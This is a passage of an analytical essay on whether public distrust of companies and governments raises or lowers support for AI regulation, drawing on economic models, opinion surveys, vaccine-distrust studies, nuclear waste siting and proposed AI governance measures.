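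Suppose a business's output is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a share α of people are civic, and each uncivic person's business does harm e. Without rules, everyone starts a business, and society gains ½ − (1 − α)e per person. With rules, a business can open only when an uncivic applicant meets an uncivic official, which happens with probability (1 − α)². The most profitable bribe is ½, so only the more productive half of those applicants pay it, and their output averages ¾. Society then gains ½(1 − α)²(¾ − e) per person.

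In an invented example, a town has 100 people whose businesses would each produce between $0 and $100, or $50 on average. Each dishonest owner does $100 of harm. If 90 people are honest, the businesses produce $5,000 and do $1,000 of harm without rules, which leaves the town $4,000 ahead. Rules would stop nearly all of that business, so the town votes against them.

If only 20 people are honest, the businesses still produce $5,000 without rules, but they cause $8,000 of harm, so the town loses $3,000. With rules and mostly corrupt officials, 32 businesses open, producing $2,400 and causing $3,200 of harm, so the town loses only $800. Residents vote for the rules even though they know most officials take bribes. They would like even stricter rules, because the town would lose nothing if every official refused every applicant. With these numbers, the town chooses rules whenever 46 or fewer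 of its 100 residents are honest.

The model has two stable outcomes because the rules affect how parents raise their children. In the dishonest town, an honest resident can't open a business and won't take bribes. A dishonest resident can expect to collect about $20 in bribes, and may also be able to buy permission for a business. Parents who expect this raise dishonest children, so the town keeps needing rules. In a town without rules, honest and dishonest owners earn the same, so even a slight personal reward for honesty leads parents to teach it, until eventually everyone is honest and nobody wants rules.

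Applied to AI, the model suggests that a voter could think regulators are corrupt and still reasonably want them to license powerful AI systems. But this depends on an assumption, stated openly by Aghion and colleagues, that corrupt officials still reduce the harm. In the model, they reduce it because the bribe deters the less productive half of dishonest owners. An AI regulator that approved every system a large company submitted would not reduce the harm, and a voter who expected that would have no reason to want such a regulator. The model also leaves out incompetence, which may be a more common worry about governments and AI than corruption.

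### Evidence from countries and individuals

Countries where people distrust each other tend to regulate business more. Aghion and colleagues compared the number of steps needed to open a business legally in up to 57 countries with answers to the World Values Survey, which asked people between 1981 and 2003 whether most people can be trusted or "you need to be very careful". Distrust accounted for about a third of the variation between countries in the number of steps. Nordic and English-speaking countries had high trust and few steps, while many Mediterranean, Latin American and African countries had low trust and many steps.

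The relationship between distrust and regulation was stronger for state regulation of minimum wages and weaker for the formality of court procedures. It did not hold within the group of poor countries, partly because some formerly socialist countries had high distrust but light regulation.

People in distrustful countries also said they wanted more government control. In surveys from the 1990s, 92 percent of Russians and 78 percent of Spaniards thought the government should control wages by law, compared with no more than a third of people in countries such as Sweden.

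Comparisons between individuals are more useful because they show whether people who are distrustful also want more government. In the World Values Survey, people with no confidence in major companies were more likely than others in their country to say the government should take more responsibility. So were people with no confidence in the civil service, but the estimated effect of distrusting companies was about six times as large. The question contrasted government responsibility with people providing for themselves, so it measures support for a welfare state at least as much as support for regulating business.

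A 2006 survey asked people in 28 formerly communist countries whether a planned economy could be preferable to a market economy. After allowing for income, education and whether the household's life had improved since 1989, distrust of foreign companies raised the probability of preferring a planned economy by 7.8 percentage points, and distrust of banks raised it by 5.7. Distrust of the government also raised it, by 3.2 points, even though the government would do the planning.

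The end of socialism offered a rough test of the model over time. Governments that had controlled nearly all business suddenly allowed private firms, in societies where people already distrusted each other. The model predicts that this would lead to more corruption, less trust and more demand for state control. Between 1990 and 2000, the probability of preferring government to private ownership of business rose by about 35 percentage points there, while distrust of civil servants also rose, by about 12 points.

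Output also collapsed in those countries in the 1990s, and people lost savings and secure jobs. Aghion and colleagues controlled for inequality, growth and unemployment, but they couldn't control for everything that made people miss the old system.

These correlations can't show that distrust causes demand for regulation. The model implies that regulation also causes distrust, by giving officials opportunities to take bribes. A third factor could also cause both, such as French-style legal systems, which are associated with heavier regulation and lower trust. In a summary of the paper, Aghion and colleagues call their evidence on demand "consistent with, if not proving" an effect of distrust on regulation. Their data also cover lasting differences between societies, whereas a scandal over a chatbot or a welfare algorithm changes opinion within a society over months.

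### Why carbon taxes are different

Distrust doesn't always increase demand for government action. For example, distrustful people usually don't support carbon taxes, which make polluters pay for the harm they do. Hammar and Jagers (2006) found that Swedes who trusted politicians more were more willing to accept a higher carbon tax on petrol. *Making carbon pricing work for citizens* (Klenert et al., 2018) points out that countries with high carbon prices, such as Sweden, Finland and Switzerland, tend to have high political trust.

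Fairbrother and colleagues (2019) found in a survey of 23 European countries that belief in climate change was more strongly related to support for fossil fuel taxes where political trust was higher. People can therefore accept that a danger is real and still reject a measure against it because they distrust those who would run it. If the same is true of AI safety measures, making the public more worried about advanced AI would do little to increase support for a measure that relies on a distrusted government.

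Distrust could make people oppose a policy that would benefit them, such as a tax with a rebate they doubt they will receive. After France's 2018 yellow vest protests against fuel taxes, Douenne and Fabre surveyed about 3,000 people on a higher carbon tax whose revenue the government would return equally to every adult. They calculated that about 70 percent of households would gain money, but only about 14 percent of respondents expected to, and most rejected the policy.

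Both sets of findings could hold if distrust raises support for rules that burden companies and lowers it for measures that burden the respondents themselves. A driver pays a carbon tax every time she fills the tank, for example, but she doesn't expect to pay for an audit of an AI laboratory. If this explanation is right, distrust may make it easier to pass rules on developers and harder to introduce measures that need public cooperation, such as identity checks for everyone who uses a powerful model.

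European opinion on climate policy partly fits this. People like subsidies for renewable energy and bans on inefficient appliances much more than taxes on fuel, although they pay for those measures too, through their taxes and the price of appliances. This suggests that support depends on whether people notice the cost. But these taxes also raise money for the government, which safety rules don't. A person might reject a tax because she thinks politicians will waste the revenue, but accept an equally expensive rule that raises none. A fair test would be to ask the same people about several measures that differ only in who pays, and then compare the answers of those who trust the government with the answers of those who don't.

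### American surveys in 2026

American surveys in 2026 found widespread distrust of AI companies. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) describes a November survey in which 33 percent of adults had confidence in technology leaders, a smaller share than for any other group the survey asked about. unwire.hk's *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭* (2026) reports on an August poll by CNBC and Generation Lab of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34. For each of nine technology executives, between 65 and 81 percent of respondents did not trust that person to handle AI responsibly.

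These questions ask people to judge different things. YouGov's November question, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), asks for a general opinion of the leaders of major AI companies. Someone could think an executive is honest but still doubt that he will handle AI responsibly, because he has to compete with other companies and satisfy investors.

Some of the distrust has causes other than AI. Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in August that people's negative view of AI was "fundamentally a crisis of trust" with causes going back decades. Amodei has an obvious interest in blaming something older than his own products, but his claim fits the evidence that much distrust predates current AI harms.

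Surveys also found doubts about the government. In a May YouGov survey of 2,064 adults for CBS News (2026), 67 percent thought US government policy probably or certainly would not "make sure that AI is used in appropriate ways". *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a press release from the consultancy Veleonis, reports that 83 percent of 1,566 registered voters surveyed in May distrusted Congress to regulate AI responsibly, but 58 percent favoured more federal regulation.

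News agencies polled on the subject again in the autumn. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that most of the 1,277 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll ending on 20 September wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* covers a poll of voters that ended in early October. The Associated Press also ran a poll with the research centre NORC, reported in *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

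| Survey, 2026 | Companies | Government | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 76% say businesses aren't transparent enough about using AI | – | 74% say government isn't doing enough to regulate AI |
| Veleonis, May | 59% name none of eight companies, or are unsure, when asked which they trust most to develop AI responsibly | 83% distrust Congress to regulate AI responsibly | 58% favour more federal regulation |
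| CBS News, May | 78% think AI companies are trying to give themselves more power | 67% doubt that government policy will ensure appropriate use | – |
| CNBC and Generation Lab, August, ages 18–34 | 65–81% distrust each of nine executives | – | 8% want no regulation |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | 73% worry that AI companies haven't done enough to prevent serious harm | – | 55% say slowing AI development would be good |
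| Reuters/Ipsos, October, voters | – | 57% say the Trump administration doesn't take AI risks seriously enough or at all; 54% say so of Congress | 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans support stricter regulation |
| Associated Press and NORC, October | – | 67% disapprove of Trump's handling of AI | About 80% call it extremely or very important that government keep AI under human control |

The government column mixes different opinions. People who think the Trump administration doesn't take AI seriously are complaining that it does too little, which is almost the same as asking for rules, and they may fully trust a regulator once one exists. The question about Congress comes closest to measuring the distrust that matters for the erosion view, because it is about whether Congress would regulate responsibly.

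People outside the United States also want rules. Researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Only 46 percent were willing to trust AI systems, and 70 percent thought AI needed regulation. In Britain, 59 percent of people have an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, a worse rating than arms manufacturers received, according to TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*.

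### Whether the same people hold both opinions

National totals show that distrust and support for rules are both common, but not whether one leads to the other. In the Veleonis figures, 83 percent of voters distrust Congress and 58 percent want more federal regulation, so at least 41 percent distrust Congress and still want more federal regulation.

Distrust may still discourage some people from supporting regulation. If the other 17 percent, who did not say they distrusted Congress, all wanted more regulation, support among the distrustful would be only 49 percent. If none of them did, it would be 70 percent. The published totals are consistent with either extreme, so they don't show whether distrust lowers or raises support.

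CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers a September poll of 2,051 adults. It reports that people tend to doubt that AI companies will manage the technology responsibly on their own, and that this doubt leads to wider calls for government restrictions. That is plausible, but the article gives no figures linking the two.

Better evidence comes from *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, which used a nationally representative 2023 US survey to compare trust with support for regulation in the same respondents. People who trusted AI companies and AI systems less were more likely to support regulation, as the demand view predicts. But people who trusted the government less were less likely to support regulation, including measures such as slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems.

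The second finding is evidence against the idea that the effect of distrust depends only on who pays. Companies bear most of the cost of slowing AI development, yet distrust of government was still associated with lower support. A simpler explanation fits better: distrust of companies raises support for rules and distrust of government lowers it, even when companies bear the cost. The effect of a scandal would then depend on whom people blame. A scandal over a harmful chatbot should raise support for regulation, while one over a government's own faulty algorithm could lower it.

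Party loyalty complicates this conclusion. A Democrat was president in 2023, and Americans trust the government more when their own party holds the White House. In May 2026, under a Republican president, 80 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans told CBS that government policy probably or certainly would not ensure that AI is used appropriately. Democrats were also more likely to want more regulation. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

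In 2026, then, the more distrustful party also wanted more regulation. This compares groups from two different surveys, so it is weaker evidence than the 2023 study. But it suggests that questions about trust in government partly measure what people think of the current president. The answers may be a poor guide to how someone would regard an agency of engineers that tests AI models.

The Annenberg survey also allows a crude test of whether people oppose rules that would burden them. People who use AI heavily have more to lose if regulation makes it worse or more expensive. Of these heavy users, 63 percent said the government had done too little, compared with 71 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month. The gap is in the expected direction but small, and heavy users may just think better of AI. The question also didn't mention any drawbacks for users. Asking them whether they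 would show identification before using a powerful model would be a more demanding test.

### Who should make the rules

People who distrust Congress but want AI rules may want another body to write them. In the CNBC poll, 40 percent of young Americans thought the federal government should set the rules for AI, and 36 percent preferred an independent body of experts. MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll in which 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

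Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 400 American voters and 120 AI researchers who should manage the risks of advanced AI (*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, 2024). More than half of each group chose international treaties, intergovernmental organisations or non-profit groups. About 26 percent of voters chose technology companies. Voters were warier of national governments than researchers were.

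These preferences make the erosion view less worrying for rules on developers, because a new agency doesn't have to inherit Congress's reputation. But Congress would still have to create the agency, or the Senate would have to approve a treaty, and people who agree that AI needs rules may disagree about which body should enforce them. An expert body would also need people to accept judgments they can't check themselves, and a poll about who should regulate AI doesn't measure whether people would accept a particular decision.

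### How much stated support is worth

Most people in two recent surveys wanted more or strict regulation of AI, but support is probably lower when people hear what they might give up. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 citizens, conducted around the end of March, 75 percent wanted AI to be somewhat or much more regulated. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), when respondents had to choose, 59 percent preferred strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25 percent preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. The two surveys also differ in other ways.

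Mentioning a trade-off doesn't always reduce support. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent said it was more important to develop AI "safely and responsibly" than to stay ahead of the rest of the world. But this wording makes the choice easy, because few people would choose to develop anything irresponsibly.

Demand for rules has also risen only modestly. The share of Americans telling Quinnipiac that the government isn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 percent in April 2025 to 74 percent in March 2026. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people twice in 2026, four months apart, and the share who thought the government had done too little rose from 65 to 68 percent, a change small enough to be chance. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49 to 61 percent. Opposition to data centres therefore grew without a clear increase in demand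 for regulation. This fits the misdirection view, although demand for regulation was already high and had less room to grow.

Worry about advanced AI was stable too. In October 2026, 62 percent of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025. Current AI harms may have changed people's opinion of companies that year, but they don't seem to have made many more people fear human extinction.

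Support for rules matters most when people care enough to vote on it, but the message-testing research found that Americans rank AI below several other issues. Newer polls suggest this may be changing. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a May 2026 Fox News poll in which 77 percent of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84 percent saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 60 percent said the same of illegal immigration.

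Neither question asked people to choose between AI and another issue. A voter can call AI regulation urgent and still choose her candidate because of food prices. A legislator who reads these polls has good reason to think she can vote for safety rules without losing her seat, but little reason to fear losing it if she votes against them. Pollsters could measure how much AI rules affect votes by asking people to choose between two candidates who differ on AI rules and on another issue, such as taxes or immigration.

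## Safety measures that need public cooperation: vaccination and nuclear waste

The erosion view should be most convincing for safety measures that need public cooperation. Parents who distrust vaccinators can keep their children unvaccinated, and if enough of them do, the disease comes back. By contrast, a law that makes an AI company test its models still benefits people who distrust the company. There is hardly any evidence yet about AI measures that need public cooperation, but researchers have studied how people responded to vaccination campaigns and nuclear waste sites after an earlier wrong.

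### A sham vaccination campaign in Pakistan

In early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and wanted DNA from the children there to confirm it. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired health workers to vaccinate local children against hepatitis B. The workers didn't know the real purpose, and Pakistan's health authorities hadn't agreed to it. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and the *Guardian* revealed the ruse on 11 July. The Pakistani Taliban had long claimed that vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims, and now they could also cite a real case when they called vaccinators spies.

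*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) compared children born before and after the news, in districts with more and less support for Islamist parties. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann expected parents in districts with more support to hear the Taliban's message more often and believe it more readily. This difference-in-differences comparison removes the effects of lasting differences between districts and of anything that changed vaccination equally across the country. The sample included 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012. The study counted a vaccination only if the interviewer saw it recorded on the child's card.

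After the news, the share of children with a first dose of polio vaccine, which averaged 42 percent, fell by 5.8 percentage points more for each additional standard deviation of support for Islamist parties in a district. Vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39 percent, depending on the vaccine, in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support compared with those at the 10th. Polio cases also rose by about 0.8 a year in each district for each standard deviation of support, which nearly doubled the average.

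Violence is unlikely to explain this. Militants killed 70 health workers in a campaign that began in July 2012, but the children in the main analysis were born before then, and vaccination drives had not become less frequent in the more Islamist districts. Parents in those districts had also become less likely to consult a formally trained doctor when a child was ill, which suggests that they had lost confidence in medicine.

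This is good evidence for the erosion view's second premise, that distrust spreads to institutions that did nothing wrong. The CIA used a hepatitis B vaccine in its ruse, yet fewer children received polio, measles and diphtheria vaccines from a public programme that had no part in it.

The study gives much weaker support to the premise that distrust lasts. Vaccination rates partly recovered among children born after mid-2012, about when vaccinators began working with religious leaders and carrying religious rulings approving vaccines. The news also might not have done so much damage without the Taliban. Mainstream media covered the ruse widely, but vaccination fell most where many people relied on religious leaders, relatives or local gatherings for their news.

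The size of the fall is somewhat uncertain because it was measured from vaccination cards. Only 3.6 percent of parents said they hadn't vaccinated their child against polio, and the share was even lower in the later survey. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann consider parents' memories unreliable, and they found no sign that families in Islamist districts had become less likely to keep a card. The increase in polio supports their view, although they had figures for only four years.

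### Why a small fall in vaccination matters

Measles shows how a fall of a few points can defeat a vaccination programme. Where nobody is immune, one person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. Suppose the number is 15. If a share *p* of the population is immune, each case causes 15 × (1 − *p*) new ones on average. An outbreak dies out only if the result is below 1, so *p* has to be above 14/15, or about 93 percent. Two doses of the vaccine protect about 97 percent of the people who get them, so nearly everyone has to take part:

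| Share vaccinated | Share immune | New cases from each case | Cases in the fifth round, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 94.1% | 0.89 | 55 |
| 95% | 92.2% | 1.18 | 226 |
| 92% | 89.2% | 1.61 | about 1,100 |

The calculation assumes that people mix at random and that the virus doesn't run out of people to infect. In practice, families who refuse vaccines often live near each other, so measles can spread in one district even when national coverage is high.

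Distrust is most dangerous to safety measures that work only if nearly everyone takes part, because a small minority can make them fail for everyone. A country can lose control of measles if 5 percent of parents stop vaccinating against it. By contrast, if 5 percent of drivers stop wearing seat belts, the country loses roughly a twentieth of the benefit, and the other drivers are as safe as before.

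### Colonial medicine in Central Africa

Between 1921 and 1956, French colonial governments sent medical teams into villages in what are now Cameroon, Chad, Gabon, the Central African Republic and the Republic of Congo. The teams forced millions of people to be examined and injected with drugs against sleeping sickness, a deadly disease. The drugs did not work well, and some patients went blind, developed gangrene or died.

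Lowes and Montero (2021), in *The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa*, used military archives to work out how many years the teams had visited each area, then compared those figures with recent health surveys. On average, children under five had received about half of nine standard vaccinations. The estimated share was 5.8 percentage points lower in areas with 15 years of visits, which was the average, than in areas with none. Adults in more heavily visited areas were also more likely to refuse a free blood test for anaemia or HIV. The estimated increase in refusals for 15 years of visits was 5.4 points, which is more than the overall refusal rate of 4.8 percent. The relationship can't be a straight line, because that would put the refusal rate in unvisited areas below zero.

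The teams might have visited places that already distrusted outsiders, so Lowes and Montero looked for a cause of visits that was unrelated to trust. Growing cassava exposed people to tsetse flies, partly because farmers soak it in water, where the flies live. Land that suited cassava better than millet, a traditional crop, therefore tended to attract more visits. Estimates based only on this variation were larger, at 12.5 points for vaccination and 8.2 for refusals. As a check, Lowes and Montero looked at the part of Cameroon that Britain had governed, where there were no French teams. Near the old border, how well the land suited cassava predicted vaccination and refusals only on the French side.

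The effect lasted for decades, and families seem to have passed it down. A person's refusal was strongly related to how often the teams had visited their own ethnic group, even after accounting for the history of other groups nearby. Distrust can evidently persist after everyone responsible for a harm has died, if the harm is severe enough and directly affects enough people.

The distrust spread from colonial doctors to modern medicine, but it did not become distrust of authority in general. In Cameroon and Gabon, where survey data were available, people in areas that colonial doctors had visited heavily trusted their neighbours, the police and local government as much as people elsewhere did. World Bank health projects did worse in these areas, by about the difference between ratings of "moderately satisfactory" and "moderately unsatisfactory", but other World Bank projects did not. If distrust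 of AI spreads in the same way, it might reduce trust in a laboratory that people associate with AI but not in the courts or the police.

### The dispute over Tuskegee

From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service observed hundreds of poor Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, most of whom had syphilis. Its doctors let the men believe they were being treated and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure in the 1940s. The Associated Press exposed the study in 1972.

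Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, examined whether the 1972 disclosure of the Tuskegee study kept other Black men away from doctors. They compared Black men aged 45 to 74 with white men and Black women of the same age, before and after the disclosure, at different distances from Tuskegee. For each standard deviation closer to the town, Black men's contacts with doctors outside hospital fell by 1.29 a year relative to white men and 0.97 relative to Black women, or 20 to 30 percent of the earlier level. Their death rates also increased. They estimated that the disclosure reduced Black men's life expectancy at 45 by up to 1.4 years, or about 35 percent of the gap with white men in 1980. In the version published in 2018, the estimate was up to 1.5 years.

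Kaestner (2024), in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, reassessed the evidence and rejected this conclusion. He found the theoretical assumptions unsupported and the statistical methods faulty, and he saw no credible evidence that Tuskegee had raised Black men's mortality. Other researchers can't easily settle the dispute because an agreement with the National Center for Health Statistics forbids sharing the data he used.

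The evidence that the Tuskegee disclosure reduced trust is also indirect. Alsan and Wanamaker took their data on trust in doctors from a 1998 survey, so they couldn't compare answers from before and after the disclosure. A 2005 survey in Baltimore by Brandon, Isaac and LaVeist found that Black residents trusted medical care less than white residents did, but that knowing about the Tuskegee study did not predict distrust.

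Alsan and Wanamaker tested whether their result was specific to Tuskegee by substituting other places in the data. Their original estimates were larger than 92 to 98 percent of the alternatives. The University of Georgia's *Study underlines role of past injustices in medical mistrust* also reports that fewer people took Covid-19 vaccines in places nearer to Tuskegee, but that distance from Tulsa, where a white mob massacred Black residents in 1921, had no such effect. The researchers attributed the difference to the federal health agencies, which had been involved in Tuskegee but not in Tulsa.

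Both tests make coincidence less likely, but neither rules out some other change around Alabama that particularly affected Black men. The Pakistani and Central African studies support the erosion view better, because they measured whether children received vaccines and nobody has challenged them as seriously.

### Dengvaxia and the Cutter accident

The Philippine government began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, a new dengue vaccine, in 2016, and more than 800,000 children received it. In November 2017 the manufacturer, Sanofi, announced that the vaccine could make dengue worse in people who had never had the disease. The World Health Organization estimated the extra risk at about two severe cases per 1,000 of these people over five years. Among people who had already had dengue, the vaccine prevented about four severe cases per 1,000.

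Filipinos' confidence in all vaccines fell sharply. Larson, Hartigan-Go and de Figueiredo (2018) reported that the share who strongly agreed that vaccines were safe fell from 82 percent in 2015 to 21 percent in 2018, and the share who strongly agreed that they were important fell from 93 percent to 32 percent. In 2019 a measles epidemic in the Philippines infected more than 40,000 people and killed more than 500.

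This evidence is weaker than the studies from Pakistan and Central Africa because it compares one country at two times, with no similar country for comparison. The fall also includes people who only moved from "strongly agree" to "agree". Measles vaccination had been declining for years before Sanofi's announcement, so the announcement can't be responsible for the whole epidemic. Still, a fall of about 60 points in three years is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that a fault in one vaccine can damage the reputation of others.

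The United States had a worse vaccine accident in 1955, and vaccination recovered. The government licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine on 12 April. Cutter Laboratories had failed to kill the virus in some batches, which paralysed about 200 people and killed 10. Cutter recalled its vaccine on 27 April, as soon as the first reports arrived. In early May the Surgeon General suspended the whole programme while inspectors checked every manufacturer. Vaccination resumed within weeks under stricter tests, and the government replaced the small laboratory that had overseen vaccines with a larger division. American polio cases fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to about 5,500 in 1957.

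Several differences might explain why Americans kept vaccinating:

- Parents feared polio more than the vaccine. The disease had infected nearly 58,000 Americans in 1952, and they knew it would return each summer. Many Filipino parents had probably never seen a severe case of measles.
- Officials could identify the bad batches and remove them. Filipino parents could not undo a Dengvaxia injection, and many didn't know whether their child had already had dengue, so they worried for years.
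- The polio campaign had an organised and popular supporter, the charity known as the March of Dimes. In Pakistan the Taliban exploited the ruse, and in the Philippines the Public Attorney's Office publicly blamed Dengvaxia for children's deaths.
- American trust in government was very high in the 1950s, so the accident was an exception to what people expected.

The Cutter accident also involved no deception, whereas in Pakistan and Tuskegee someone used medicine as a cover for something else. That difference can't be the whole explanation, because Dengvaxia was also a faulty product rather than a deception, and Sanofi announced the problem itself. With so few cases, nobody can say which difference mattered most. The Cutter accident does show that people can still accept a safety measure even after the measure itself has caused serious harm.

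### Where to bury nuclear waste

Spent nuclear fuel remains dangerous for many thousands of years, and most experts want to bury it deep underground. In 1987 the US Congress told the Department of Energy to study only one burial site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, beside the range where the government had tested nuclear weapons.

In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste*, Slovic, Flynn and Layman (1991) analysed what people associated with an underground nuclear waste repository. The answers were overwhelmingly negative, and many mentioned danger or death. The researchers argued that the government's mishandling of waste at its weapons plants had helped to create a profound distrust that nobody could erase quickly. At the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington State, for example, waste had leaked from storage tanks into the ground. Documents made public in 1986 showed that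 the plant had also released radioactive iodine over nearby communities in the 1940s without telling residents.

This resembles the erosion view's account of AI, because a government body caused harm with a technology and then met resistance to a measure meant to make the technology safer. But the resistance required little spillover of distrust. The department that wanted to bury the waste was also responsible for the weapons plants, so people in Nevada had good reason to doubt its assurances.

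Nevada's governor vetoed the site in 2002, but Congress overrode him. The department applied for a licence in 2008. The Obama administration tried to withdraw the application in 2010, and Congress stopped funding the work the following year. In 2015 Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff concluded in a review that the design met most of the requirements, though the department still lacked the necessary land and water rights. Ten years later the site was still unlicensed and held no waste. About 90,000 tonnes of spent fuel remained in storage around the country, mostly at power plants, and the government had paid utilities more than $10 billion in damages for failing to collect it.

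Finland and Sweden have got much further. The Finnish municipality of Eurajoki accepted a repository in 2000, and the company Posiva has since built it, under the name Onkalo. Posiva applied for an operating licence in 2021, and the nuclear regulator was still reviewing the application in late 2025. In Sweden, the company SKB chose Forsmark in 2009, the municipality of Östhammar agreed in 2020, and the national government approved the project in 2022. Construction began in January 2025, and SKB expects to start burying fuel in the late 2030s.

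Municipalities in both countries could refuse to host a repository. SKB's early test drilling met protests in the 1980s, and the company left Storuman and Malå after the towns voted against further studies in the 1990s. It eventually found two willing municipalities, which agreed that the one not chosen would receive most of the local development money. A public fund also paid environmental groups to scrutinise SKB's plans. A right to refuse may itself create trust, much as Slovic's students said they would trust a nuclear plant more if a local board could close it.

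Distrust was only one difference between these places and Nevada. Eurajoki and Östhammar already had nuclear power plants, whose jobs and taxes many residents valued, while Nevada had none. Harry Reid, a Nevada senator who opposed the project, was also US Senate majority leader from 2007 to 2015. Even a trusted department might have failed to impose a repository on a state with so little to gain and such a powerful senator.

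The same distrusted department opened a repository elsewhere, in a salt formation near Carlsbad, New Mexico, where local leaders had wanted the project for its jobs. It has buried waste from nuclear weapons production there since 1999. An independent group of scientists examined the department's plans on the state's behalf. A drum of waste burst underground in 2014 and released radiation, but the site reopened in 2017. Carlsbad accepted the waste even though the department was distrusted nationally, and a disposal programme needs only one willing town.

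### Which AI measures resemble these

Measles vaccination needs nearly everyone to cooperate, and a nuclear waste repository needs one community to agree. The most prominent proposals for controlling advanced AI need neither kind of cooperation. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) proposed safety standards for the most capable models, registration and reporting by the companies that develop them, and possibly licences. These rules, like the audits that Brauner and Chan proposed, apply to developers. Citizens who distrust the regulator can vote against the politicians who support it, but they can't make the rules fail by ignoring them.

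Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that cloud computing companies identify customers who rent enough computing power to train an advanced model, and report them to the government when necessary. A few large companies would do the checking, and very few customers use that much computing power, so the plan would not require ordinary people to cooperate.

Some measures need nearly complete compliance but little public trust. An advanced model might help someone design a dangerous virus, and that person might then order the DNA from a commercial supplier. Biosecurity experts therefore want suppliers to screen orders and customers. As with measles vaccination, a small gap can defeat the measure, because a customer whom most suppliers reject needs to find only one that doesn't check. But the gap would come from a careless company or a government that doesn't enforce the rule, rather than from public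 distrust.

Identity checks are closer to vaccination because they apply to individual users. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring some organisations to verify a representative's identity before using certain advanced models through its programming interface. Someone who refuses the check loses access, so the company can enforce it without persuading her, whereas an unvaccinated child can still catch measles and pass it on. Distrust would undermine identity checks mainly by sending people to services without them or to models they can download and run themselves.

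Personhood credentials depend more directly on public acceptance. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed them as a way for people to prove online that they are human without revealing who they are, since capable AI systems may soon be able to impersonate people on a large scale. A government or another trusted body would issue one credential to each person. If many people suspected the issuer of tracking them and refused to enrol, websites that required the credential would lose much of their audience. A credential that few people have would do little good, although there is no sharp threshold like the one for measles.

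The AI safety measure most similar to these cases is vaccination itself. Carter and colleagues (2023), in a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, recommended better pandemic preparedness as one defence against the misuse of AI in biology. If someone used AI to make a contagious pathogen, governments might need millions of people to accept a new vaccine within months. The studies from Pakistan and Central Africa would then apply almost directly, although they concern distrust of medicine. A chatbot scandal would make such a campaign harder only if it also made people distrust doctors or health officials, and none of the vaccination studies tested whether distrust spreads in this way.

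Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose that countries develop the most advanced AI only in a single, highly secure international facility and prohibit such work everywhere else. Like a nuclear waste site, the facility would need a host community, and many American communities would resist the large data centre it requires. But only one community would have to accept it, and the Finnish and Swedish experience suggests looking for a willing one and giving it the right to refuse. The prohibition elsewhere would be harder to achieve because it depends on agreement between governments.

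A safety measure that applies to a few companies today may need much wider cooperation later. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), who think advanced AI would probably kill everyone, suggest international monitoring of anyone who owns more than about eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024. That would include many universities and small firms. If developers find ways to train dangerous models with less computing power, or release them for anyone to run at home, regulators will have to persuade or police many more people. Distrust would then matter more than it does now, when the most capable models depend on a few companies' data centres.

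## Whether failures strengthen or weaken regulators: drugs, nuclear power, Covid-19 and social media

Rules on AI developers need an agency that can enforce them, and defenders of the erosion view doubt that public anger will keep one funded and staffed for years. Past failures involving drugs, nuclear power, Covid-19 and social media offer a partial test, because we can see what happened to the regulators afterwards.

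### American drug law

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a drug for streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The law didn't require safety tests, and the company checked only the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance. The elixir killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981).

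The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists, who helped recover more than 234 of the 240 gallons. The agency could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an elixir, which implied that it contained alcohol. If the label had said "solution", the FDA would have had no legal authority to recover it. The company's owner denied responsibility, while the FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, blamed the weak law and asked Congress for a stronger one.

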